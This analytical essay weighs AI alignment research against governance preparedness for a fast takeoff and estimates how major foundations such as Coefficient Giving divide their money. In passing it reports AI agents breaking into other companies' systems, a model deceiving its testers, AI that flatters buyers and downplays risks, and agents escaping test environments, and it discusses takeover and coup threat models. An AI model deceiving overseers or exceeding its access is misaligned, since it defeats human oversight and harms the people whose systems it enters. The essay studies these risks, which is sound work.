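People could lose control of the future even if nobody tried to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call one such scenario gradual disempowerment. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, people voluntarily hand one job after another to more competent AI systems until they have little influence left. Governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. A state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to represent them. AI might also shape culture so strongly that citizens would struggle to organise in response. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

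Competition drives gradual disempowerment. A company whose managers insist on making every decision themselves may lose business to one that leaves decisions to AI, even if the owners of both would rather keep people in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams work more efficiently but reflect their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people care about long before AI does it alone. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* predicts that the process will take only a handful of years.

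Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, doubts that all humans would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he guesses that, if alignment is solved, this outcome is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He argues that people would stop earning wages, but those who owned shares or land would still have an income, which aligned AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages too, governments could tax those wages. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and then agree to prevent it. Davidson accepts that most other people might lose their influence to a human elite.

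Critics of these notes answered that people can keep power on paper after losing it in practice. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how the government spends it. Similarly, an AI system that serves a ministry might not serve the minister. Property depends on a state that protects it, and a person who can no longer earn a wage might never recover from losing their savings. Another participant disputed the royal example, objecting that English and French kings lost their power through rebellions and executions, which look more like a violent takeover than a slow drift.

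In Davidson's most convincing version of the scenario, AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. About 20 companies compete to sell it, and customers choose systems that flatter them and play down the risks. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. He doubts that this would last, since millions of AI researchers would be working on better alignment in the meantime. If he is right about the mechanism, part of the disagreement is over what solving alignment means. These pressures would remain if systems merely did what each buyer wants, but would weaken if systems told people unwelcome truths.

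*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. Citizens who are losing their jobs can still vote, and they might vote to stop the process. But most countries would not hold a national election before a fast takeoff was over.

Davidson would mostly leave the problem for later, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic way of restoring it. So a funder worried about gradual disempowerment could concentrate on keeping handovers reversible, for example by having a ministry retain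 staff who can overrule and replace its AI systems. That would cost much less than keeping people in every job, and people would still have access to good advice from AI.

### What can wait for aligned AI

If aligned AI will be better than people at solving governance problems, money spent on those problems today could be wasted. On this view, superintelligence will either be misaligned and take over, leaving nothing to govern, or be aligned and able to design weapons treaties and space law itself. That would mean a funder should spend everything on alignment.

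MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for some problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, paying people to search for new drugs by hand helps patients only until that happens, after which AI will accomplish far more than they do. They say the argument fails if a problem arrives before AI can help, if the chance to solve it disappears early, or if work done now affects when AI's help comes, what it is like or who receives it.

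Opportunities can disappear early because new treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, however good the advice. The politicians and chief executives in office when takeoff begins will also probably still be there when it ends. Precedents matter too, because they can last for decades. The last major international treaty on space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years, so a new one negotiated soon could still apply during an intelligence explosion.

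Other opportunities last only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of building superintelligence first and controlling everything, and an 80% chance of ending up with nothing. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources, since its people would benefit far more from the first 20% than from the rest. Its rival has an 80% chance, and for the same reason might prefer a guaranteed 80%. Both could therefore agree to share. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to give anything away. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making the winner keep its promise is very hard, and hope that AI could help enforce such agreements.

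The test gives clear answers in two cases, atomically precise manufacturing and an AI-enabled coup. In atomically precise manufacturing, machines would assemble almost any stable material atom by atom. They could produce targeted medicines, but also "mirrored" bacteria that the immune system could hardly fight.

| Question | Atomically precise manufacturing | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Will the problem arrive before AI can help solve it? | Probably not | Probably |
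| Will it be much harder to get agreement later? | Perhaps | Yes |
| Does the outcome decide who controls the AI? | Not directly | Yes |

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of manufacturing to come late in a period of very rapid technological change. By then, governments should have superintelligent advisers who understand the machines, while anyone writing detailed safety rules today would have to guess how they will work. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore see little value in preparing now, though they would like a few people to become experts in case the technology affects other problems.

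A coup could come much earlier than an AI takeover, because ambitious people who already hold office or run a company could use AI that isn't capable enough to take over alone. If they succeeded, nobody else could ask a later superintelligence to restore democracy, because the coup's leaders would control it. Agreement on safeguards is also easiest to get now. Almost everyone in the United States might currently support a rule that no small group may seize the government, but people who see a chance to gain power will fight restrictions on it. So a grant for drafting rules on military AI, or for auditing models for secret loyalties, passes the test easily.

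Many problems are harder to sort because their urgency depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Chan and colleagues point out that models able to help design a virus might appear before good safeguards against misuse. Leaving a problem to AI also works only if leaders take AI's advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, though they could listen to impartial experts. Getting governments used to good AI advice is therefore worth funding early, even for problems that can otherwise wait.

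### Higher stakes and less time

A fast takeoff would bring many of these decisions at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed by imagining the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

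Speed can also raise the stakes, by turning a small lead into a permanent one. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country whose economy is twice the size of its rival's stays twice as large if both grow at the same rate. But if growth itself keeps speeding up, the leader pulls away even when both follow the same path. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time $t$ is $e^{t^2}$. If one country is a single unit of time ahead, the ratio of the two economies is

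$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}$$

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large when $t$ is 1 and about 150 times as large when $t$ is 2. The equation is a toy model, and in reality the follower might copy the leader's technology or receive some of it under an agreement. But it shows why a decision about sharing power could matter far more if made before an explosion than halfway through one.

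Forethought thinks a slower takeoff would give institutions earlier warning and more time in which AI systems under human control can help them. It expects this to help most with problems that almost everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophes such as pandemics first, then concentration of power, damage to society's ability to reason, and the corruption of human values. A fast takeoff removes these advantages, so plans and powers prepared in advance are probably most useful for the problems near the top of that list. Preparation can do less where people disagree about whether there is a problem.

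In a slow takeoff, a funder could wait to see whether alignment research succeeded before paying for any of this. Suppose a $20 million programme to protect armed forces against secret loyalties takes two years and is useful only if alignment is solved. If takeoff lasts ten years, the funder can watch the research for the first few years and start the programme only once a solution looks likely. If takeoff lasts four months, the programme has to start at least 20 months before takeoff, when nobody knows whether the research will succeed. If the chance of success is 50%, half of such programmes would be wasted, so each useful one would in effect cost $40 million. That can still be a good price, but a funder should use the $40 million figure when comparing the programme with a research grant.

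### If a solution is unlikely

At a 10% chance of solving alignment, the same programme would cost $200 million for each time it proved useful. Whether research would then be the better use of money depends on what it can achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $u \times g$ is 0.3, and that $20 million could raise either $u \times g$ by 0.005 or $s$ by one percentage point. The research is worth 0.003 whatever the value of $s$, while the programme is worth $0.005s$, so the programme is better only if the chance of a solution is above 60%. But if alignment is unlikely to be solved because the problem is almost impossible, $20 million will probably raise $s$ by less than a percentage point, and research might lose its advantage.

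The case for putting governance first is strongest for people who are optimistic about alignment. In the discussion of *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, one participant thinks alignment is more likely than not already good enough, which would make institutions the main problem. Another strongly disagrees, because future AI will differ from today's. Events in 2026 favour the second view. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and the company had to hold back a model that deceived its testers, so current methods do not reliably control even today's models.

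How soon AI arrives also matters. Forethought concludes that work to improve a future without takeover probably does the most good if fully automated AI research is at least ten years away, mainly because takeover is then less likely. Someone who expects a fast takeoff in 2028 thus has an urgent reason to prepare for the world after alignment, but that world is also less likely to exist.

Some of this work stays valuable even as a solution to alignment becomes less likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust their systems with weapons and government offices, and could not easily use other people to control them. Preventing coups would therefore also reduce the risk of AI takeover. By contrast, a treaty on mining asteroids or a law on the rights of AI systems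 is useful mainly if people are still in charge, so a funder who is pessimistic about alignment has much less reason to pay for either.

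## How funders have divided their money

To compare the value of another dollar for governance with another dollar for alignment, a donor needs to know how much each field already receives, but the largest funders don't publish separate figures. Foundations announce totals for "AI safety", list only some of their grants, and often combine money they have paid with money they hope to give. A donor who wants to know which field is more neglected therefore has to estimate the split from incomplete information.

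### One grant that changes the early record

According to a public dataset of AI safety funding from 2005 to June 2026, governance grants grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020 and $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance received 43% of the two fields' combined funding that year.

Including one large grant changes that account. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, committed $55 million over five years, or an average of $11 million a year, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The dataset's governance figure for 2020 is far smaller than $11 million, so the annual series must omit the grant from most of the years CSET was spending it. Adding $11 million to each year raises governance funding to $12.5 million in 2020 and $29.4 million in 2023,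 more than technical safety received that year. With this adjustment, governance funding slightly more than doubled over those three years instead of growing twelvefold.

Large grants also skew the totals for technical safety. Open Philanthropy gave $43.2 million to technical safety in 2017, but $30 million of it was general support for OpenAI. Outsiders' counts also miss much of the funding. The dataset lists about $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, while the funder reports $46 million.

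None of this includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. An estimate based on staff numbers put that spending at about $32 million in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million) for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture. Including it would put technical work well ahead of governance again, even with CSET counted. Those companies have since grown much larger, so their internal spending probably matters more now.

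### Coefficient Giving's billion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. By September 2026, it was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Funding for technical research has grown fastest. Coefficient Giving reported in March that the foundation's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If all of those grants belong to the larger portfolio, their share of it rose from 27% to 45%.

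Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for technical safety research went to more than 200 projects and averaged less than $800,000. This year it gave $160 million to one organisation, Resolution, which will do large-scale alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. The grant is the foundation's largest for AI safety and exceeds its total funding for technical safety research in 2025.

Commitments can run for several years, so researchers won't spend the whole billion in 2026. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years to expand its work on AI control, meaning methods to stop models from doing damage even if they are misaligned. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $58 million a year.

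In March the chief executive, Alexander Berger, still thought AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because staff might prioritize longer-term growth. The foundation has since sped up. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Most of the grants above $20 million that the foundation has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Decisions this quick would be valuable in a takeoff lasting a few months, because an ordinary grant process might take longer than that.

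### Whether the billion includes governance

Coefficient Giving describes the portfolio as technical AI safety, security and field-building. It does not mention governance, and policy comes up in the announcement mainly because the foundation had just hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Read literally, that description excludes governance grants from the $351 million and the billion. But the boundary may not be strict, because the announcement gives the Epoch AI grant as an example of the expansion, and Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the governance team, was one of the two people who recommended that grant.

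Coefficient Giving has separate staff for AI governance but publishes no budget for it. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Watney took over US AI policy from Muehlhauser in July, while Muehlhauser's team kept the rest of governance and international policy. Watney also oversees a fund for economic growth, so even if his team's total budget were published, it would not show how much goes to AI.

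The foundation's public grant lists allow a rough estimate of its governance funding in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform that channels donations to AI safety projects, counts $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and $85.0 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks in general, for a total of $409.3 million. Subtracting the $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building leaves about $58 million that might have gone to governance.

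That estimate would be too low if the public lists omit technical grants, because the subtraction would then remove money that the total never included. It would be too high if the general fund spent part of its money on risks other than AI. Subtracting only the $157 million for technical research leaves $252 million, which is an upper limit on governance funding among the listed grants. Governance must have received much less than that, because the $252 million also covers security and training programmes.

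Individual grants show how little of the governance money an outsider can identify with confidence:

- $2,995,207 for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, in February 2025, from Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*.
- $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips, from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.
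- $1,610,178 for SeedAI, a policy nonprofit, from Open Philanthropy's general grant database.

These total $10.3 million. They are examples from lists the foundation kept under its old name and may span more than one year, so the total is a minimum for a few recipients, not an annual budget.

A donor has to read the grants one at a time to tell policy work from technical work, because filtering the database by subject doesn't separate them. GovAI's grant is under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so a search for AI grants would miss it. SeedAI's is under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", as is a University of Texas project on AI safety and computational complexity theory.

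If $58 million is about right, Coefficient Giving spent six times as much on technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 as on governance. The sizes of individual grants follow the same pattern. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The money for Resolution would pay for 40 of these projects at the top of that range for two years.

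### What other foundations plan and what they have paid

Manifund's estimates for all the funders it tracks add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, even though its giving more than doubles. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another's programmes.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
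|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M on public lists | Over $1B | Commitments the funder expects to make by the end of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60M | $200M | A target from a hiring page that Longview has removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Up to $100M | A plan that also covers causes other than AI |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | About $100M | A target, with over $60M raised by August |
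| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M, about $29M of it for AI | $63M | Grants recommended in the main round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Expected, with no awards from this year's calls announced by November 1 |

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the largest gap between plans and payments. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers defence against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by November 1. According to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September but had paid out just under $200 million.

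Funding plans can also collapse, as the FTX Future Fund's did in 2022. The founders of a cryptocurrency exchange financed the fund, which launched that year with a pledge of about $160 million. When the exchange went bankrupt in November, the fund had paid only $18.7 million to AI safety recipients that outsiders could identify, and some of them had to return money.

Coefficient Giving's billion is better documented. By mid-October its public lists for 2026 showed about $287 million in grants. They did not yet include the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute, which total another $240 million. Individual grants therefore account for about $527 million, although the lists include some work on governance and other risks that the billion may not cover.

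Longview advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants for them to make. It directed more than $75 million to all causes in 2025, including at least $60 million to AI, over twice as much as the year before. It doesn't publish how much goes to technical work and how much to governance, so outsiders can't tell which field its 2026 target, the third-largest sum in the table, would help.

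Other funders are easier to classify. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academic research. Its 2026 calls covered trustworthy AI, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and safety when several AI systems interact. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, leans towards governance, the only AI programme it names. Astralis also leans towards governance, supporting international cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China, and governance capacity in Europe. Its grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. If Macroscopic and Astralis both reach their targets, they could add more to governance in 2026 than Coefficient Giving did in 2025, even after allowing for their other work.

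The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the fund's 89 recommended recipients based on their websites and estimated that AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million. Neither that estimate nor the fund's 2026 tracks (Main, Freedom and Fairness) separate research from governance. But Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which suggests a substantial part goes to governance.

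Dustin Moskovitz's money is counted under several funders in these figures. He and Cari Tuna are the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, and he supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Manifund lists him among the funders of Lightcone Commons, a new programme that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Because part of the money in all three comes from him, a donor could overestimate how independent their support for the same policy group is.

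### Government money

Governments have funded AI safety on a large scale since about 2023. The public dataset records about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and its forerunner, a government taskforce. Another $74 million comes from ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, and $36.5 million from Canada's AI safety institute. With smaller programmes in Australia, the EU and the United States, the total is about $339 million. That is 44% of the money in the individual grants and programmes the dataset records, but this overstates governments' share because the dataset includes only $177 million of Open Philanthropy's grants.

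The UK institute is a clear case of preparedness, since it gives a government its own staff to test advanced models, but it also funds alignment research. Its Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from the government, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others. The backers don't disclose their individual shares, and adding the whole pool to Schmidt's or OpenAI's own giving would count some of it twice. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At that valuation, each year's computing power would be worth more than the entire Alignment Project, but researchers cannot use it to pay salaries.

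The US AI Safety Institute, which appears in the dataset with $10 million for 2024, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI now also works with the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation on AI Forge, a programme that uses government money to fund technical research at universities on interpretability, control and robustness. The programme's current round offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year.

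Most government spending on preparedness doesn't appear in lists of grants, because the officials who write emergency plans or inspect companies are paid from ordinary departmental budgets. These lists therefore overstate technical research relative to preparedness. They also omit company safety teams, which has the opposite effect. Nobody publishes enough data to show which omission is larger.

### Sorting evaluation, security and field-building

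The dataset lists the British taskforce under field-building and the Canadian, Australian and EU institutes under evaluation. It classifies none of them as governance, although all of them help governments understand or test AI. Field-building comes to $326 million and evaluation to $97 million, together 55% of the $764 million in individual grants. More than half of the recorded money could therefore count as either institutional preparedness or technical alignment.

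Funders sort grants by purpose, so their categories do little to separate technical alignment from institutional preparedness. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divide the foundation's work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility includes both tests for deceptive models and journalism about AI. Safeguards include methods for training honest models, legislation and research into new international institutions. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications to one programme for training people in alignment, evaluation, governance, information security and the economics of AI.

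The effect is clear in a small set of Coefficient Giving's grants from about 2025 and 2026 whose purposes are known. Resolution's $160 million is for alignment research, and Epoch AI's $68 million is for evaluation and data. Redwood's $70 million could count as security, since AI control treats a company's own models as possible saboteurs. Field-building grants total about $37 million, with $25.6 million for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, $10 million for Tsimerman's institute and $1.6 million for the London Initiative for Safe AI. Grants to the four governance recipients total $10.3 million.

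| Grants counted with governance | Technical side | Governance side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance only | $335M | $10M | 33 to 1 |
| Governance and field-building | $298M | $48M | 6.3 to 1 |
| Governance and evaluation | $267M | $78M | 3.4 to 1 |
| Governance and security | $265M | $80M | 3.3 to 1 |
| Governance and all three | $160M | $186M | 0.9 to 1 |

The same $345 million can thus look like a portfolio with almost no governance funding or one with slightly more governance than technical funding. These ratios are not a reliable guide to Coefficient Giving's overall funding, because the foundation publicised its largest technical grants and many governance grants are missing. But its complete 2025 figures, which include $58 million for governance, also depend heavily on classification. The ratio of technical to governance funding is 6 to 1 if security and field-building count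 as technical, and about 0.6 to 1 if they count as governance.

Some of the mixed cases can be settled by asking what would be missing without each grant. Without Epoch AI, governments and the public would have worse information about how fast AI is advancing, so its grant belongs mostly with preparedness. Redwood mainly produces methods for handling untrustworthy models, so its grant is technical, although its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Field-building grants could be split evenly between the two categories, because BlueDot's graduates may work in either. Sorted this way, the grants in the table divide about 2.6 to 1 in favour of technical work.

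Including the missing governance grants would probably lower that ratio, and including company spending on alignment would raise it. The comparison between a governance dollar and an alignment dollar depends directly on the ratio, so moving from the first row of the table to the last changes the result by a factor of almost 40. A claim that governance is badly neglected is meaningful only if it comes with a rule for classifying spending on evaluation, security and field-building.

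### How little money is labelled for a fast takeoff

AI governance is much broader than preparation for a fast takeoff. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* groups CSET with the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, as sources of training and advice for governments on subjects such as technological competition between great powers. That advice might help in an emergency, but officials would also want it if AI took 30 years to develop. The 2020 account's list of governance grants is deliberately broad and includes every grant Open Philanthropy made at least partly for its effect on governance.

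Coefficient Giving's later call for governance proposals was narrower, excluding projects without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. This rules out much ordinary technology policy, but it doesn't require projects to address how quickly the danger could arrive. A project on chip exports or liability law could qualify without helping a government act within weeks.

One of the three dangers Berger and Oehlsen single out is that military and information systems could change too quickly for the international community to react. But the policy work they list consists of if-then commitments, safety standards, think tanks, proposed laws and research on international coordination, of which if-then commitments come closest to emergency preparation. The list has no contingency plans, reserve staff or government exercises, and takeoff speed appears only as something to forecast.

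None of the four identifiable governance grants, which total $10.3 million, mentions emergencies or takeoff in its title. These titles understate the amount that supports preparation for a fast takeoff. GovAI can spend its general support on emergency planning, and Open Philanthropy was among the donors whose gifts helped pay for RAND's crisis exercises. No total has been published for the field's spending on such preparation.

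The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as an agent escaping from its test environment. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders contribute. A working inspection system could help detect problems sooner, but the prize is still open and the money has not been paid.

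The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme also overlaps with preparedness. Better defences against engineered viruses or cyberattacks would be useful whether AI improved over months or decades, but they would help less with an AI company that was automating its own research too quickly.

If a tenth of Coefficient Giving's estimated governance spending in 2025, or about $6 million, went to preparing institutions for a fast takeoff, then its spending on technical safety, security and field-building was about 60 times as large. The tenth is a guess, and counting government budgets would reduce the imbalance. Still, the example shows how governance can look moderately well funded while this part of it gets very little.

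### The reasons funders give

Coefficient Giving expanded its technical grants because it thought the work had become easier to fund well. In early 2025 its technical team concluded that more capable AI had made safety experiments more tractable. Coefficient Giving says that by then the field had enough useful research directions, and that money and talent had become the main constraints. The team published a detailed call for proposals with about $40 million available, and gave almost four times that amount across all its technical grants that year.

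The foundation was cautious about governance early on for a different reason. In a 2020 passage that Berger and Oehlsen quote, Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure whether faster AI development would help or harm. So the foundation funded research institutions and training, and supported people who disagreed with one another.

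By 2025 the foundation was more confident. Berger and Oehlsen think governments have policy tools they should use immediately, though the two are usually sceptical of regulation that does little about the worst risks. They want safety policy to keep the support of both American parties and warn that it faces well-financed opposition. Watney gave another reason to spend on policy when he joined in July 2026. He said a good response to AI will require capable institutions, many of which do not exist yet.

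Funders also worry that a badly chosen grant could do harm. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process does not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. This year it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and harms were disputed. Such review probably matters more for political advocacy than for laboratory research. The fund admits that problems in this year's process delayed some decisions.

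A funder's financial interests can also affect which field it can support credibly. Coefficient Giving and its main funder, Good Ventures, now invest in some companies working on AI and biosecurity, but by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so they have no financial stake in companies their policy grants might affect. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, by contrast, depends on a company that strict AI laws would bind. The foundation can easily fund better biological defences or tests of AI models, but a campaign for the power to shut down OpenAI's systems would need another funder.

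Several funders are moving quickly because they expect donations to grow. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than the same amount in two years. EA Funds makes a similar case for its new Transformative AI Fund, which supports technical safety and governance. EA Funds cites an estimate that people made rich by AI could want to give an additional $37 billion to $100 billion a year. The new fund started with only about $1 million of its own and replaces one that had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. It will typically make grants below $150,000 to people starting projects that larger funders would overlook.

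Short timelines are the other reason for haste. Berger wrote in March that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted its progress much better than he had. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what the foundation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. In March she was still hiring and sorting through possible projects. The other AI teams still spread their money across different timelines, and the foundation says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

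Zabel's team is the clearest sign that a large funder is planning specifically for advanced AI to arrive early. But its budget isn't public, its projects might be technical, political or both, and short timelines don't necessarily mean a fast takeoff.

Most of these reasons explain why a funder is spending more, or sooner. They don't show that another dollar for Resolution would do more good than another dollar for an emergency response team. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, but it has not published the estimates outsiders would need to check whether its split between alignment and governance does this.

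## What the next grant can buy in each field

A field's budget and record show what donors' money has achieved on average, but not what the next dollar would achieve. A research group that has made ten important discoveries with $10 million has spent an average of $1 million on each. Another $1 million might achieve nothing if the group can't find anyone good to hire, or it might produce two discoveries if its researchers are idle for lack of computing power. It might also pay for work that somebody else was about to fund.

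### What companies and governments would pay for anyway

Even without grants, AI companies will probably pay for alignment research that improves their products, such as work on stopping models from lying about what they did. Between January 2022 and July 2024, three leading AI companies published 80 papers on safe AI development, covering nine approaches. None of the papers covered two other approaches that academics and nonprofits were exploring, so grants for those two were less likely to replace company money. The count is more than two years old, though, and companies don't publish everything.

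A company has less reason to pay for research that could delay its products, such as a stricter test of whether a model hides its aims. Still, industry money already reaches outside researchers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a technical safety research nonprofit, lists a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among the funders.

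Governments could pay for their own preparation, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, but voters rarely reward it. A grant for an emergency plan therefore probably funds some work that would otherwise wait until an incident persuades others to pay. Under the accord with the Trump administration, leading AI companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, so a donor who paid for those audits now would mostly save the companies money. A grant to develop a test that the auditors lack would still help.

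The value of a grant also depends on who else would have funded the project. If another safety foundation was about to fund it, the grant frees that foundation's money for the next project on its list, which may be almost as good. If an AI company was about to fund it, the company can spend the money on more capable models instead.

New donors may soon replace some of today's grants too. Anthropic's staff have promised to give away shares that could be worth billions once they can sell them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, concluded that his donations would do more good before that money arrived. If returns are logarithmic, a charity that expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year can do ten times as much with an extra dollar this year as with an extra dollar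 next year.

That reasoning applies only to groups the new donors will support. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that they will favour work compatible with Anthropic's business, such as alignment research and evaluations, and give little to groups that want to stop or restrain the company. If so, advocates of restraint will stay short of money for longer, and a later donation to them will keep more of its value. The prediction is based on incentives, because most of the donations have not been made yet.

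### Whether policy is more neglected than research

Much of Dickens's case for advocacy depends on his claim that technical research receives far more money than policy. He admits that he did not seriously try to estimate either amount. Rethink Priorities' summary of his report gives a quick estimate that work on getting safety measures adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research.

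This counts policy research together with technical research, so it does not compare alignment with governance. Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates, so advocacy could be badly neglected even if governance as a whole is not. A funder can learn little from the estimate about emergency planning, which is neither research nor advocacy. Dickens's point about companies is more useful. They pay for a lot of safety research, but he thinks they use their policy budgets mostly to oppose regulation, so their money widens the gap.

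Dickens had roughly estimated the tradeoff a year earlier, in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). He guessed that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend only $1 billion. Because he was very unsure of both figures, his model still gave research some chance of success. An extra donation matters most when success and failure are about equally likely. In his model, a dollar for policy did about three times as much good as a dollar for research. More pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while a nearly even chance of solving alignment without government intervention pushed it below 1.

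Dickens chose policy before he built the model, and he says that if its results had contradicted his choice, he would first have tried changing the model. One of its results also looks too extreme. He began with a 50% chance that solving alignment would cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and reports that raising the lower figure to $10 billion cuts the value of research to about zero. If spending is fixed at $1 billion and the cost follows the log-normal curve he used, the same change lowers the value of the next research dollar by only about a quarter, so something else in the model must cause the rest of the drop.

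A reader's objection is especially relevant to an intelligence explosion. The decisive moment might be a meeting where executives choose whether to assign 10% or 20% of their AI workers to alignment research. A campaign that won several laws but made those executives despise the safety movement could then do more harm than good. Dickens answered that this assumes alignment is basically easy, takeoff is slow and executives are open to persuasion, though he became less sure of his own position. The reader replied that the argument requires only about a year with a new generation of models every few months.

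Another reader pointed out that policy groups do much of their work in private. Dickens corrected his description of MIRI after its chief executive said he had just made his third trip to Washington that year, mostly to meet policymakers. Outsiders who count only public work will overestimate how neglected policy is.

In spring 2026, a contributor to an online forum for donors argued that individuals should stop giving to safety research and fund political work instead. The contributor reasoned that research groups were already receiving tens of millions of dollars each, and that companies could ignore their findings unless a law required otherwise. Among the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, the contributor counted only three for policy. Commenters pointed out several missed policy grants of more than $1 million, including those to GovAI and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative,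 and the contributor conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method.

The large research grants are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show how much money the recipients have, not whether they could use more. A foundation that gives a group $30 million presumably expects the last million to be useful. The argument about adoption is stronger, at least for safety measures that cost companies money, but researchers have to invent a test before a law can make companies run it.

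### Limits on growth

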